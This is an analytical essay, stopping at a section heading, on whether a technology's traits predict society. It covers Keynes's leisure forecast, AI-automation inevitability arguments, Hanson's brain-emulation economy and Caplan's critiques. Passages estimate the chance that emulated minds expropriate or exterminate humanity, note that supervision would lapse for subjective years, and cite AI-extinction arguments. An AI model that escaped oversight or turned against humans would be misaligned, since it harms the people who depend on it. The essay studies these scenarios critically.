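# Why the Characteristics of a Transformative Technology Are a Weak Guide to the Society That Follows

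## What it means to deduce a society from a technology

A deductive forecast is a prediction about society based on reasoning from what a technology can do. The forecaster assumes a property of the technology (for instance, that machines can do every job more cheaply than people), adds general premises about how people or states behave, and works out what kind of society must result. Economists, engineers, military writers and AI researchers have argued this way. The best-known example is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes attached numbers and a date to his forecast, so most of it can be checked.

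### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes wrote as the Great Depression was setting in, but he looked past it. He reckoned that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, while technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930, which implies growth of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

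From there he went on to work. Some needs, which he called absolute, people feel whatever their neighbours have. Once people had satisfied those, he thought, they would prefer to put their energies into something other than earning. They would still want a little work to keep them content, and society would share out what remained in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". He attached two conditions to the broader claim that mankind was solving its economic problem: no important wars and no important increase in population. Nor was he alone in his conclusion. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller made similar forecasts, as The Roots of Progress recounts in *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*

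The prediction about living standards has held up well. Real disposable income per person in the United States rose from $7,231 in 1930 to $52,095 in 2024, both in 2017 dollars, according to *Real Disposable Personal Income* (2025), a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 2024 figure is 7.2 times the 1930 level and 6.7 times the level in 1929, before the slump. In *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts puts British output per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. Neither of Keynes's conditions held, because the Second World War broke out nine years after he wrote and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Incomes still reached the range he predicted, so the failed conditions do little to explain why working hours didn't fall as far as he expected.

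Fifteen hours a week is 780 hours a year. In 2024 the average worker put in 1,796 hours in the United States, 1,512 in Britain, 1,491 in France and 1,331 in Germany, according to OECD figures in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from JILPT, Japan's national labour research institute. A note in the table says national levels are not strictly comparable, but differences in measurement can't explain the gap between these figures and 780. The average workweek in American private-sector jobs was 34.4 hours in October 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026).

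The timing of the failure matters as much as its size. Benjamin Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) traces the full-time American week from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. Anyone checking Keynes's prediction in 1970 would have found hours still falling at nearly the old rate. Then the decline stopped, and the week was as long in 2012 as it had been in 1980.

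*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calculates that American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007. If hourly pay had kept pace with output, a worker who cut a 47-hour week to fifteen hours would have earned nearly twice a 1930 income by 2007. A fifteen-hour week was therefore affordable, but it would have meant giving up most of the extra income that people in fact received. Technology widened the range of possible combinations of income and leisure. To predict which combination would result, Keynes also needed premises about wants, bargaining and law.

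Keynes did argue for the premise about wants, but his argument is the weakest part of the essay. Higher pay lets people afford more leisure, but it also makes each hour of leisure cost more in lost earnings, and Keynes needed the first effect to be much larger than the second. The labour economist Richard Freeman, quoted by Econlib, thinks Keynes underestimated how strongly economic incentives lead even well-off people to work long hours. There is also far more to buy than in 1930. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse remarks in *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* that few people would now accept a 1930 standard of living in exchange for a fifteen-hour week, because they would have to do without a washing machine or a car.

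Keynes said almost nothing about bargaining. He argued from averages, and an average can rise while most people gain little. Friedman finds that the median American family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only 0.3 per cent a year after that. At the average rate for 1947 to 2012, it would multiply by about three and a half over a century, which is below Keynes's range. Friedman blames distribution mainly because this slowdown coincided with the end of the decline in working hours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* likewise attributes the failure of Keynes's prediction to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s.

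Even so, technology may matter as much as institutions, or more. Friedman notes that most economists attribute widening inequality mainly to changes in production technology, which made some skills more valuable and others less so. Because inequality rose in all the major industrial economies, they doubt that any one country's institutions explain much of it.

The effect of law is easier to see. The economist Kaushik Basu (2024) points out in *What Keynes' Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong* that Europeans have a legal right to at least four weeks of paid holiday a year and that American workers take fewer days off. The OECD series, which is meant for tracking each country over time, also shows hours falling at different rates in rich countries. Between 1995 and 2024, annual hours per worker fell by about 14 per cent in Japan and 13 per cent in Germany but by 5 per cent in the United States,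 although all three countries had much the same machines available. Part-time work, which the figures include, accounts for some of these declines.

Keynes's forecast looks more accurate when leisure is measured over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a British man of twenty could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, and that his expected waking hours outside paid work rose by 58 per cent. That is more than the 53 per cent in the lifetime forecast that Crafts thinks Keynes might have made using the population assumptions of the 1930s. But if housework, which men now do more of, is excluded, leisure rose by only 42 per cent, against a forecast of 56.5 per cent. About three-quarters of the extra retirement came from longer lives, which were not part of Keynes's argument. People also had to pay for those years, which Crafts thinks is one reason they kept working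 long weeks before they retired.

### The form of the argument

Without its particulars, the argument looks like this:

1. The technology has property P.
2. People will adopt it.
3. Nothing else outweighs P.
4. So society takes form F.

P is a characteristic that the forecaster assumes for the sake of argument. Keynes assumed a large and lasting rise in what an hour of work produces (P) and deduced a society of leisure (F). The argument also needs a general premise about behaviour to link P to F, such as his claim that people with enough will turn away from earning.

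A valid argument of this kind can still fail to establish its conclusion, because validity guarantees the conclusion only if every premise is true. Doubts about the individual premises also add up. Suppose a forecaster gives the first premise a probability of 0.8, the second 0.8 if the first is true, and the third 0.8 if both are. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. F could be more likely than that, since society might reach it by some other route, but the argument itself supports a probability of only about 0.51.

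Forecasters usually defend the first premise at length and the second briefly, and they tend not to state the third at all. The third is awkward to state because it denies the force of an open-ended list of other influences, such as laws, customs, rival desires, shortages, and the interests of whoever owns the machines. Keynes went further than most by naming war and population and arguing about wants. But on who would make sure that work was "as widely shared as possible", he wrote only that "we shall endeavour" to do it.

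### When a technology dominates

The third premise, in its strong form, is the dominance assumption: the technology leads to much the same outcome whatever the institutions and choices around it. (People who believe this of technology in general hold one version of technological determinism, a much-disputed doctrine.) Stated in words, the assumption is slippery, and probability helps to pin it down. Let T be the technology, O an outcome, and I a set of institutions, meaning the laws, organisations, property rights and settled norms under which people act together. Then

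P(O | T) = Σ P(O | T, I) × P(I | T)

where the vertical bar means "given" and the sum runs over all the institutions that might be in place. In words, the probability of the outcome given the technology is an average of its probabilities under each set of institutions, with more weight on the likelier ones. The technology dominates, for that outcome, when P(O | T, I) hardly changes as I changes.

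If a technology produces some outcome with probability 0.9 under one regime and 0.2 under another, and the two regimes are equally likely, the right forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A forecaster who implicitly assumes the first regime will say 0.9, which is far too confident even if the reasoning about the technology is correct. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.85, the same assumption would do almost no harm, because the average would be 0.875.

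A technology can dominate without making the outcome predictable, as it does when the outcome has a probability of 0.5 under every regime. A confident forecast can also be sound without dominance. In the first example, if the 0.9 regime were 95 per cent likely, the average would be 0.865, close to what the careless forecaster said. But that confidence would rest on a claim about politics, and the forecaster would need to argue for it. The weights are also conditional on T, because a technology can make some institutions more likely than others, for example by ruining the states that resist it. This might be the main way a technology shapes society.

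Whether a technology is dominant also depends on the outcome being predicted. Industrial technology looks fairly dominant for the outcome "incomes rise at least fourfold in a century" across the countries Keynes had in mind. The United States and Britain both passed that mark, and Avenir Suisse puts Swiss income at about six times its 1930 level. There is no such evidence for the outcome "people work fifteen hours a week", and hours have moved differently from one rich country to the next. Even the income result is weak evidence of what the same machines would have done under very different institutions, since all three countries are market economies with elected governments.

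### Four questions, and two ways to fail

Arguments about a technology's future often run together four questions that need different evidence:

- Can anyone build it?
- Will people adopt it?
- What will it do on the way?
- Where will it end?

Engineering can settle the first question and leave the others open, because a working machine may still be too expensive, illegal or unwelcome. People most often confuse the last two questions. An endpoint is the lasting state a society is supposed to reach once a technology has had its full effect. Intermediate outcomes are everything between the technology's arrival and that state, including who adopts it, when, under what rules and to whose benefit.

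Keynes cared about the endpoint. He saw that machines might displace workers faster than the economy found new uses for them, which he called "technological unemployment", but he dismissed this as "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Someone who was twenty when the essay appeared in 1930 turned sixty-five in 1975 and spent an entire working life in what Keynes treated as a transition, so the intermediate outcomes were the ones that mattered to that person.

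Some economists now forecast only the near term instead. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports that Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years and expressed scepticism about longer-term forecasts of its effect on research productivity. Such an estimate may be useful to a finance ministry even though it doesn't predict the society that eventually follows.

A forecast can be wrong, or it can be too vague or undated to use. Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week by 2030, and because he gave a number and a date, we can tell that he will be wrong unless working hours collapse. His broader claim that the economic problem might be solved, "or be at least within sight of solution", is much harder to score, because judges could disagree about almost any rich country. More recent predictions often have this second weakness. Avenir Suisse cites the banker Jamie Dimon,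 who has said that today's children may one day work three and a half days a week, and Elon Musk, who foresees a future in which "no job is needed". If a forecast has no date, the forecaster can explain any miss as a delay, and a government deciding this year on pensions or working hours learns very little from it.

The dispute over deductive forecasts is mostly about how far to accept the third premise. Some writers hold that one can deduce the endpoint of a sufficiently powerful technology, because societies with very different institutions will eventually become much alike. Others hold that institutions and political choices decide the outcome, so the same technology can lead to quite different societies. Writers with an intermediate view think it depends on competition. They argue that the technology largely determines the outcome where firms or states that decline it lose ground to those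 that adopt it, and that people have more choice where this pressure is weak.

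## The case that a technology's endpoint can be deduced

Two works carry this argument furthest. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue from history that people have little control over which technologies arrive, and conclude that AI will take over virtually all human jobs. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, starts from one imagined technology, a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer, and deduces a whole society from it. Barnett and colleagues try to show that the dominance assumption is true of any technology that is useful enough. Hanson mostly adopts the assumption so that he can get on with the deduction, and he says so. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a similar style that superintelligent AI would end in human extinction.)

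### Evidence from the history of invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay closes with a job advertisement. They picture humanity as a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay the water. The argument has six steps:

1. Inventors reach a new technology soon after its prerequisites exist, and often several reach it at once.
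2. Societies with no contact between them arrive at much the same technologies.
3. Attempts to forgo a technology fail if it gives quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute.
4. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that only assists them.
5. Machines will therefore do virtually all human jobs.
6. People will be much better off as a result.

Nearly all the historical evidence is about what people invent and whether they can refuse to use it. The claims about society come at the end and receive far less discussion.

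They cite striking cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. In a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a language model like GPT-4 existed only from around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

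The argument that a technology's endpoint can be deduced is old. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made it in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton pooled earlier catalogues into 1,546 cases of invention and found the pattern one would expect if inventors were interchangeable.

How much such cases prove depends on how many inventions had only one inventor. We can't work that out from the catalogues because, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, their compilers never surveyed inventions as a whole. A list of 150 duplicates could come from 200 inventions or from 20,000. The famous cases are also the ones where people had most reason to look for a rival claimant. The legal fight over the telephone cost millions of dollars, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, and nobody spends that much looking for rival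 inventors of a minor improvement.

Even a complete survey would not show whether a society with different laws and wants would have made the same discoveries. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, under the same patent law, and could read the same science. Hall and Héroult both worked in market economies with demand for cheap aluminium. When two people in such similar conditions make the same discovery, we learn only that neither was indispensable.

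Barnett and colleagues draw their evidence from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years. Yet according to the essay, both had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, currency and the concept of zero. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax collectors and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

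The essay lists the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, and Luke Drago uses that example to attack this step in *Technocalvinism*. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, although one of the Maya's raised, paved roads ran for more than sixty miles. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago isn't persuaded, because people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and the Incas loaded packs onto llamas without ever harnessing them to anything. Either way, these societies had the wheel and did not use it for transport, which suggests that a list of what people know how to make is a poor guide to how they live.

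Wheeled transport did reach everyone in the end, as defenders can reply. But the Spanish brought it to Mexico, so its arrival there resulted from contact and isn't evidence of convergence.

The essay's main evidence that societies themselves converge is the similarity between the Aztec and Spanish governments, but the authors picked these two agrarian empires because they were alike. Drago notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state of their own. The differences between the two empires also mattered more to the people involved than the similarities. The Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel weapons and horses, and by 1521 they and their local allies had conquered the Aztec capital.

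### Bans and substitutes

Barnett and colleagues address two apparent counterexamples to the claim that people can't refuse a useful invention. Americans nearly gave up on nuclear power, and human cloning has not gone ahead anywhere.

They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. They argue that the proper test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They accept that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. Only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible, so they think it is too early to draw a lesson.

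These answers are reasonable, but they narrow the thesis. The essay first claims that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. After the discussion of cloning, the claim covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. The authors also grant that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, which is usually all a legislature wants to do.

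Drago calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up had no decisive advantage. He is right if they judge the advantage after the outcome is known. They could answer him by stating beforehand how large an advantage must be to be decisive and how long a ban must last to count against the claim, but the essay gives neither figure.

His other objection is harder to answer. Whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people decide to develop. For a long time fossil fuels had no affordable rival. Governments and investors funded renewable energy while it was still uneconomic, and now it competes on cost. This took decades, and it worked only because cheap solar panels were physically possible. Still, a technology can lack a substitute at one time and have one at another, and the essay treats the lack of a substitute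 as a fixed property.

The authors' historical examples of failed bans give their argument mixed support. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. These two cases support the argument because both governments failed to contain a technology. In the third, the authors write that Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to curtail the growth of Protestantism. That is a claim about society, and the outcome varied widely. Printers worked in Spain and Italy as well as in England, yet Spain and Italy stayed Catholic. In the terms of the earlier formula, the press came close to dominating the outcome "printing spreads" but was far from dominating "the country turns Protestant".

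### From automated work to a society

Barnett and colleagues infer full automation from an example about cleaning. A cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in each room, but once an engineer builds a robot that cleans unaided, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They believe machines could in principle do any task, so they expect the same to happen in virtually every job. They also expect any nation that rejects AI to fall far behind the rest.

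This is a persuasive account of what employers will want to buy. Drago replies that people will pay heavily for AI that keeps them employable, and that such tools could keep humans competitive for a long time by making up for whatever machines do badly. That reply gets weaker as machines improve. He also accuses Mechanize of inconsistency, since a cause that is bound to win doesn't need recruits. This objection fails because people can believe that something will happen anyway and still want it sooner, or want to profit from it. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that the remaining choice is whether to hasten it.

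Even if the essay is right that machines will do every job, much about the resulting society is still open. A few shareholders might own the machines, or every citizen might own an equal share of them. The government might answer to voters or to nobody. The essay describes what life would be like in a short passage about abundance, medical cures and relief from pain, but it doesn't explain how these would reach people who no longer earn wages.

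The gap matters because another technological determinist reaches the opposite conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay, accepts that methods of production shape societies. Rice farming, for example, requires more cooperation than wheat farming because it needs shared irrigation. Plough farming rewards physical strength, and cultures that practise it tend to be more patriarchal than those that farm with hoes. But the writer finds the same reasoning alarming when applied to AI. Governments that don't need their citizens' labour have less reason to treat them well, and citizens would then depend on the kindness of rulers or on whatever power people without economic value can keep. Both sides start from full automation but disagree because they make different assumptions about rulers, which can't be deduced from the technology.

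The reply also questions how reassuring it is to know an endpoint. Its writer thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India came with the displacement of millions and the deaths of hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. An observer in 1900 who predicted independence for all three would have been right, but would have missed most of what their people cared about.

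### A society built on copied brains

Few writers have argued as directly or specifically as Robin Hanson that a technology's endpoint can be deduced. He first set out his case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which is about copying human minds into computers. He thought this technology would change so much that one could foresee its effects without knowing what came before it, and he compared it to a sight on the horizon "much clearer than the terrain inbetween".

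The technology is the em, short for brain emulation. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain, model how each type of cell processes signals, and run the whole model on a fast computer. The em would have that person's memories, skills and habits. Hanson thinks engineers could do this without understanding how a brain works as a whole, as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without knowing how it works.

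In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap, then applies standard results from physics, economics and other social sciences. Where theory leaves something open, he picks the value that is most likely or simplest to analyse, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In the resulting scenario, ems take almost all jobs, crowd into a few hot, dense cities and work most of the time, while humans live on the margins of society, supported by their investments. Hanson told Klein (2016) in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* that ems typically think about 1,000 times as fast as people. The whole era might last only a year or two of human time, and he doesn't claim to know what would follow, so even this detailed forecast doesn't reach a lasting state.

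Hanson thinks such a scenario is worth working out even if it may never happen. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the future is important enough to deserve a hundred books on different scenarios, so any with at least a one per cent chance deserves one. He thinks ems pass that test, and he would like betting markets to estimate which technologies are coming.

This is a good defence of writing the book, but the one per cent standard covers only the technology. Hanson needs a separate argument that social science can predict the rest. In a passage that the blog Slate Star Codex quotes, he cites the costs of batteries and solar cells as examples of successful forecasts beyond the immediate future. But the price of a device is much easier to forecast than the society that uses it.

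The 1 per cent may also be too high now. Hanson assumed that AI built by other methods would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, and progress since 2016 has made that look unlikely. But his reasoning about wages depends on cheap copying rather than on brain scans, and other kinds of AI are also cheap to copy.

### Why free copying lowers wages

Hanson's 1994 paper derives the wage result from the example of a single contract lawyer who is an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, perhaps after repaying a loan for its computer. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their pay a little, and she keeps agreeing until pay reaches the lowest level she would accept. Other lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing ones can fill the market. Over time, the ems who accept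 the lowest pay become most of the population.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that when N copies are at work, one more hour of labour adds 1000/N to output, so each extra copy is worth less than the one before. Suppose also that the computer, power and cooling for one copy cost 1 an hour. With 100 copies at work, an employer will pay up to 10 for another hour, so anyone who can supply it for 1 has a reason to make a copy. Copying stops when 1000/N falls to 1, at N = 1000. The wage is then 1, and each em earns just enough to keep itself running.

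Now suppose the law allows only 200 copies. An hour's work is then worth 1000/200 = 5, although the technology is the same. Each copy produces 4 an hour more than it costs to run, or 800 an hour in total, and the law also decides who gets that money.

| Rule | Copies | Value of an hour's work | Total surplus over running costs | Who receives the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | Nobody |
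| Cap, and ems own themselves | 200 | 5 | 800 | The ems |
| Cap, and copies are property | 200 | 5 | 800 | Their owners |
| Cap, and the state auctions licences at full value | 200 | 5 | 800 | The state |

Better technology would not raise wages under free copying. If every worker became five times as productive, so that an extra hour added 5000/N, there would soon be 5,000 copies and the wage would still be 1. Under the cap, the wage would rise to 25. This is why the economy is called "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can outgrow production.

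However, a cap leaves the economy as a whole poorer. In the original example, going from 200 copies to 1,000 adds about 1,600 an hour to output (1000 × ln 5) and 800 to running costs, a net gain of about 800. Total pay is 1,000 in both cases, so the whole increase in output goes to whoever owns the land, buildings and machines. This fits Hanson's advice in 1994 that politicians would do better to tax copies than to forbid them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out.

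Hanson's own figures are looser, and he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of running costs once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found about as many useful small adjustments to their minds. In passages that Econlib reproduces, he also states two assumptions, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. If they did organise, they could hold their numbers at 200 and earn 5 an hour without legal backing.

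In the growth model of Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first raise human workers' pay by making them more productive, but pay can drop later as computers take over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also concludes that wages could fall if the supply of AI workers grows much faster than the supply of factories, roads and other capital. People who own shares or land could still do very well. Hanson told Klein that humans would be rich "collectively", and he recommended ensuring that everyone has assets or insurance. Without such a policy, someone with no assets does not benefit from a high average, a problem that Keynes's forecast also had.

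Hanson knows that a law could prevent the fall in ems' wages. He sets the possibility aside because a limit on copying would need strong global coordination and close surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage. In the example, with 200 copies at work, a 201st would earn almost 5 an hour and cost 1, so any country that ignored the limit would make a large profit. Elsewhere on Econlib, he admits to assuming that "our social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many find lamentable". He defends this as a forecast of what happens if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it, because he thinks people need to know where events are heading before they can usefully try to change them. This is a sensible reason for studying the default, but it makes the book's forecast conditional on a political assumption, that societies will not make that effort.

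### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, thinks ems are astronomically unlikely. In a review on Econlib, he grants them for the sake of argument but disputes nearly everything Hanson concludes from them.

Caplan begins with which people employers would copy. Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people, and he often reasons that ems would behave as humans do in similar situations. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, who have little personal life and are content to serve without complaint. If they did, ordinary human behaviour would be a bad guide to how ems behave. In a later Econlib post, Caplan adds that no simple academic theory predicts who gets copied, and that if he is right about this and about slavery, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong.

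His argument about slavery follows from the same premise. Caplan (2016) argues that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. The humans who made the first copies would control which brains they used and what the copies woke up to. Caplan thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that masters can't tell how much each one can do. With ems, masters could find out by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death and seeing what they achieved. They could then demand the same from every other copy under threat of torture. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he finds this future less horrible than it sounds.

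Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had never claimed ems would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He argued that threats of pain seem to work for routine physical labour, but that ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan replied on his blog, Bet On It, that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb quickly even though they were not.

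Neither of them has much evidence about whether terror gets good work out of highly skilled people who can't leave, which is the point that divides them. Caplan relies on one striking case. Hanson relies on studies of free workers and a quick review of the history of slavery. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) argues in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that this review contains some plain errors. Hanson was also closer to Caplan's view in 1994, when he wrote that investors might use drugs or torture to change ems' values, rerunning the experiment from identical starting points, and that if this worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them", though he suspected that it wouldn't be necessary.

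Two further points favour Hanson. In *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, he observes that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would have to expect decent treatment or someone would have to kill them against their will. Close supervision would also be difficult. Peter McCluskey, a reader, noted in a comment under Caplan's post that a human owner who checked on ems once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time. For ems running at 1,000 times human speed, the gap between checks would be about 2.7 years.

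Hanson says that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning ems. In the example above, free copying removes all of it. But he also estimates that wages could reach four times running costs, and at that level an owner could keep up to three-quarters of what a slave produced. Slavery would be unprofitable only if competition pushed wages to the bottom of his range.

The two economists also tried to measure how much depends on the disputed premise. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged it 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson set aside 4 of the 23 passages Caplan had chosen, mostly as misreadings or quibbles. Of the other 19, he counted 12 disagreements, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 arose because Caplan thought ems would be robot-like. Without those six, the figure falls to about 32 per cent.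 An assumption about hiring that has nothing to do with the technology thus changes the verdict on almost a third of the passages. The exercise measured how far two economists agreed, since nobody can yet check the claims against events.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about growth. Hanson adopts a doubling time of one month for the em economy, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year, partly because he thinks factories could soon copy themselves in weeks. Caplan objects in his review that something as simple as zoning could slow this down, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replies that obstacles also held back farming and industry until people overcame them, and that a city or nation might overcome them this time in order to dominate the world. His reply assumes that some government would be willing and able to remove the obstacles,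 which is again a premise about politics.

Caplan's last objection assumes the opposite, that ems really are as human as Hanson describes. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary people would live as the new world's retirees, because ems who robbed or killed them would endanger the laws and markets that ems also rely on. But ems would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be around 40 per cent per human year.

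His arithmetic works if a year contains about 100 generations. The chance that none of them does it is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.61, which leaves a risk of 39 per cent. The number of generations is open to question, however. At 1,000 times human speed, a year holds 1,000 years of em experience. That makes about 33 generations if each lasts thirty years, and only 10 if a generation is as long as the century-long career that Hanson described to Klein. The result is very sensitive to both inputs:

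| Generations per human year | Risk of 0.1% each | Risk of 0.5% each | Risk of 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 33 | 3% | 15% | 49% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 87% |

Nobody knows which cell is right, and the formula also assumes that the risk stays the same from one generation to the next. But Caplan has found a real weakness, because a small risk that people could live with for centuries becomes serious when centuries pass in months. Hanson did not dispute the calculation, but replied that a reasonable hope is "quite different" from an assurance that there is nothing to worry about. Reporting on their public debate in October 2016, Caplan wrote on Econlib that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year at 30 per cent. Hanson commented underneath that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

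The risk in each generation would depend partly on how the law treated ems. Hanson argued in 1994 that violence is less common between groups that share institutions and friendships, and he warned that treating ems as property might be "especially unwise". If he is right, the slavery that Caplan predicts would make expropriation more likely, unless employers had also selected ems too docile to rebel.

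## The case that institutions and choices decide the outcome

Hanson and Caplan disagreed mostly about premises that have little to do with brain emulation, such as whom employers would copy and what governments would allow. People who think institutions decide the outcome would expect this, because they see a technology as one cause among many and think the deductive forecaster has left out the others. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made this objection in general terms in *A System of Logic* (1843). He was criticising political theorists, but his criticism also applies to forecasts about machines.

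### Mill on reasoning from a single cause

Mill called a political argument "geometrical" if it treated society as though only one force acted on it. A theorem in geometry stays true whatever other theorems are true, but in mechanics two forces can cancel each other and leave a body at rest. A deductive forecast is geometrical in this sense when it assumes that nothing else outweighs the technology.

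Mill's main example was the school of Jeremy Bentham. Bentham's followers argued that people mostly pursue their own interests, so rulers will govern well only if their interests match the people's, and that only the fear of losing power can produce that match. Mill did not object to the parliamentary reforms they wanted, but he thought both claims were false. Rulers also follow the habits of their class and the traditions of earlier rulers, sometimes against their own interests. And their interests can match the people's without elections. A medieval king who wanted to strengthen his power had good reason to suppress anarchy, which was also what his subjects needed.

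Similar arguments now appear in predictions about AI. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that governments will have less reason to treat citizens well once they don't need their labour. Mill could have accepted this as a description of one influence on rulers, but he would have rejected the stronger claim that such governments will treat their citizens badly, because it assumes that no other influence matters.

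Bentham's followers knew there were other causes and made many allowances for them in practice. Mill didn't think this was enough, because someone who builds a theory on a few causes and leaves the rest to judgement will pay too much attention to the causes in the theory and probably underrate the others. A forecaster who deduces a whole society from a machine's characteristics and then adds a paragraph of caveats makes the same mistake.

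Mill thought social science had to be deductive, because no two societies are alike enough for a fair experiment. But he wanted researchers to deduce from many causes. They should work out what each cause would do by itself, combine the effects, and compare the result with history.

He admitted that nobody could combine the effects of separate causes precisely. Even astronomers couldn't calculate exactly how three bodies move under each other's gravity, and a society has far more than three causes at work. Social science could therefore establish only tendencies, meaning what a cause will do unless something counteracts it. If, to use invented numbers, better machines alone would cut the working week by 18 to 22 hours, and people's growing wants alone would lengthen it by 2 to 22, the combined effect could be anything from a cut of 20 hours to a rise of 4. A forecaster who knows the effect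 of the machines quite precisely still can't say whether hours will fall.

Knowing tendencies is still useful, because a government can encourage good ones and obstruct bad ones without knowing the final result. As Mill put it, "knowledge insufficient for prediction may be most valuable for guidance". He also saw that the only direct test of a forecast is the event itself, which comes too late to help anyone decide. His remedy was to check whether the premises of the theory behind a forecast could have predicted the present and the past, and to distrust the forecast if they could not.

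Mill allowed economists to reason from a single motive where it was the main cause of behaviour. They could assume that people want wealth and dislike labour, as long as they corrected their conclusions afterwards. But he complained that English economists treated local arrangements as universal. They assumed separate classes of labourers, capitalists and landlords, although in India the state owned nearly all the land and French farm workers often owned theirs. They also assumed fierce competition, which Mill thought existed only in Britain and the United States.

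Hanson's argument about em wages is respectable by this standard, because wages depend heavily on costs and competition and he states what he assumes about both. His claims about how ems would treat humans are much weaker. Mill thought there could be no separate science of government, because the character of a people affects government at every step.

### Why Ricardo's and Marx's forecasts failed

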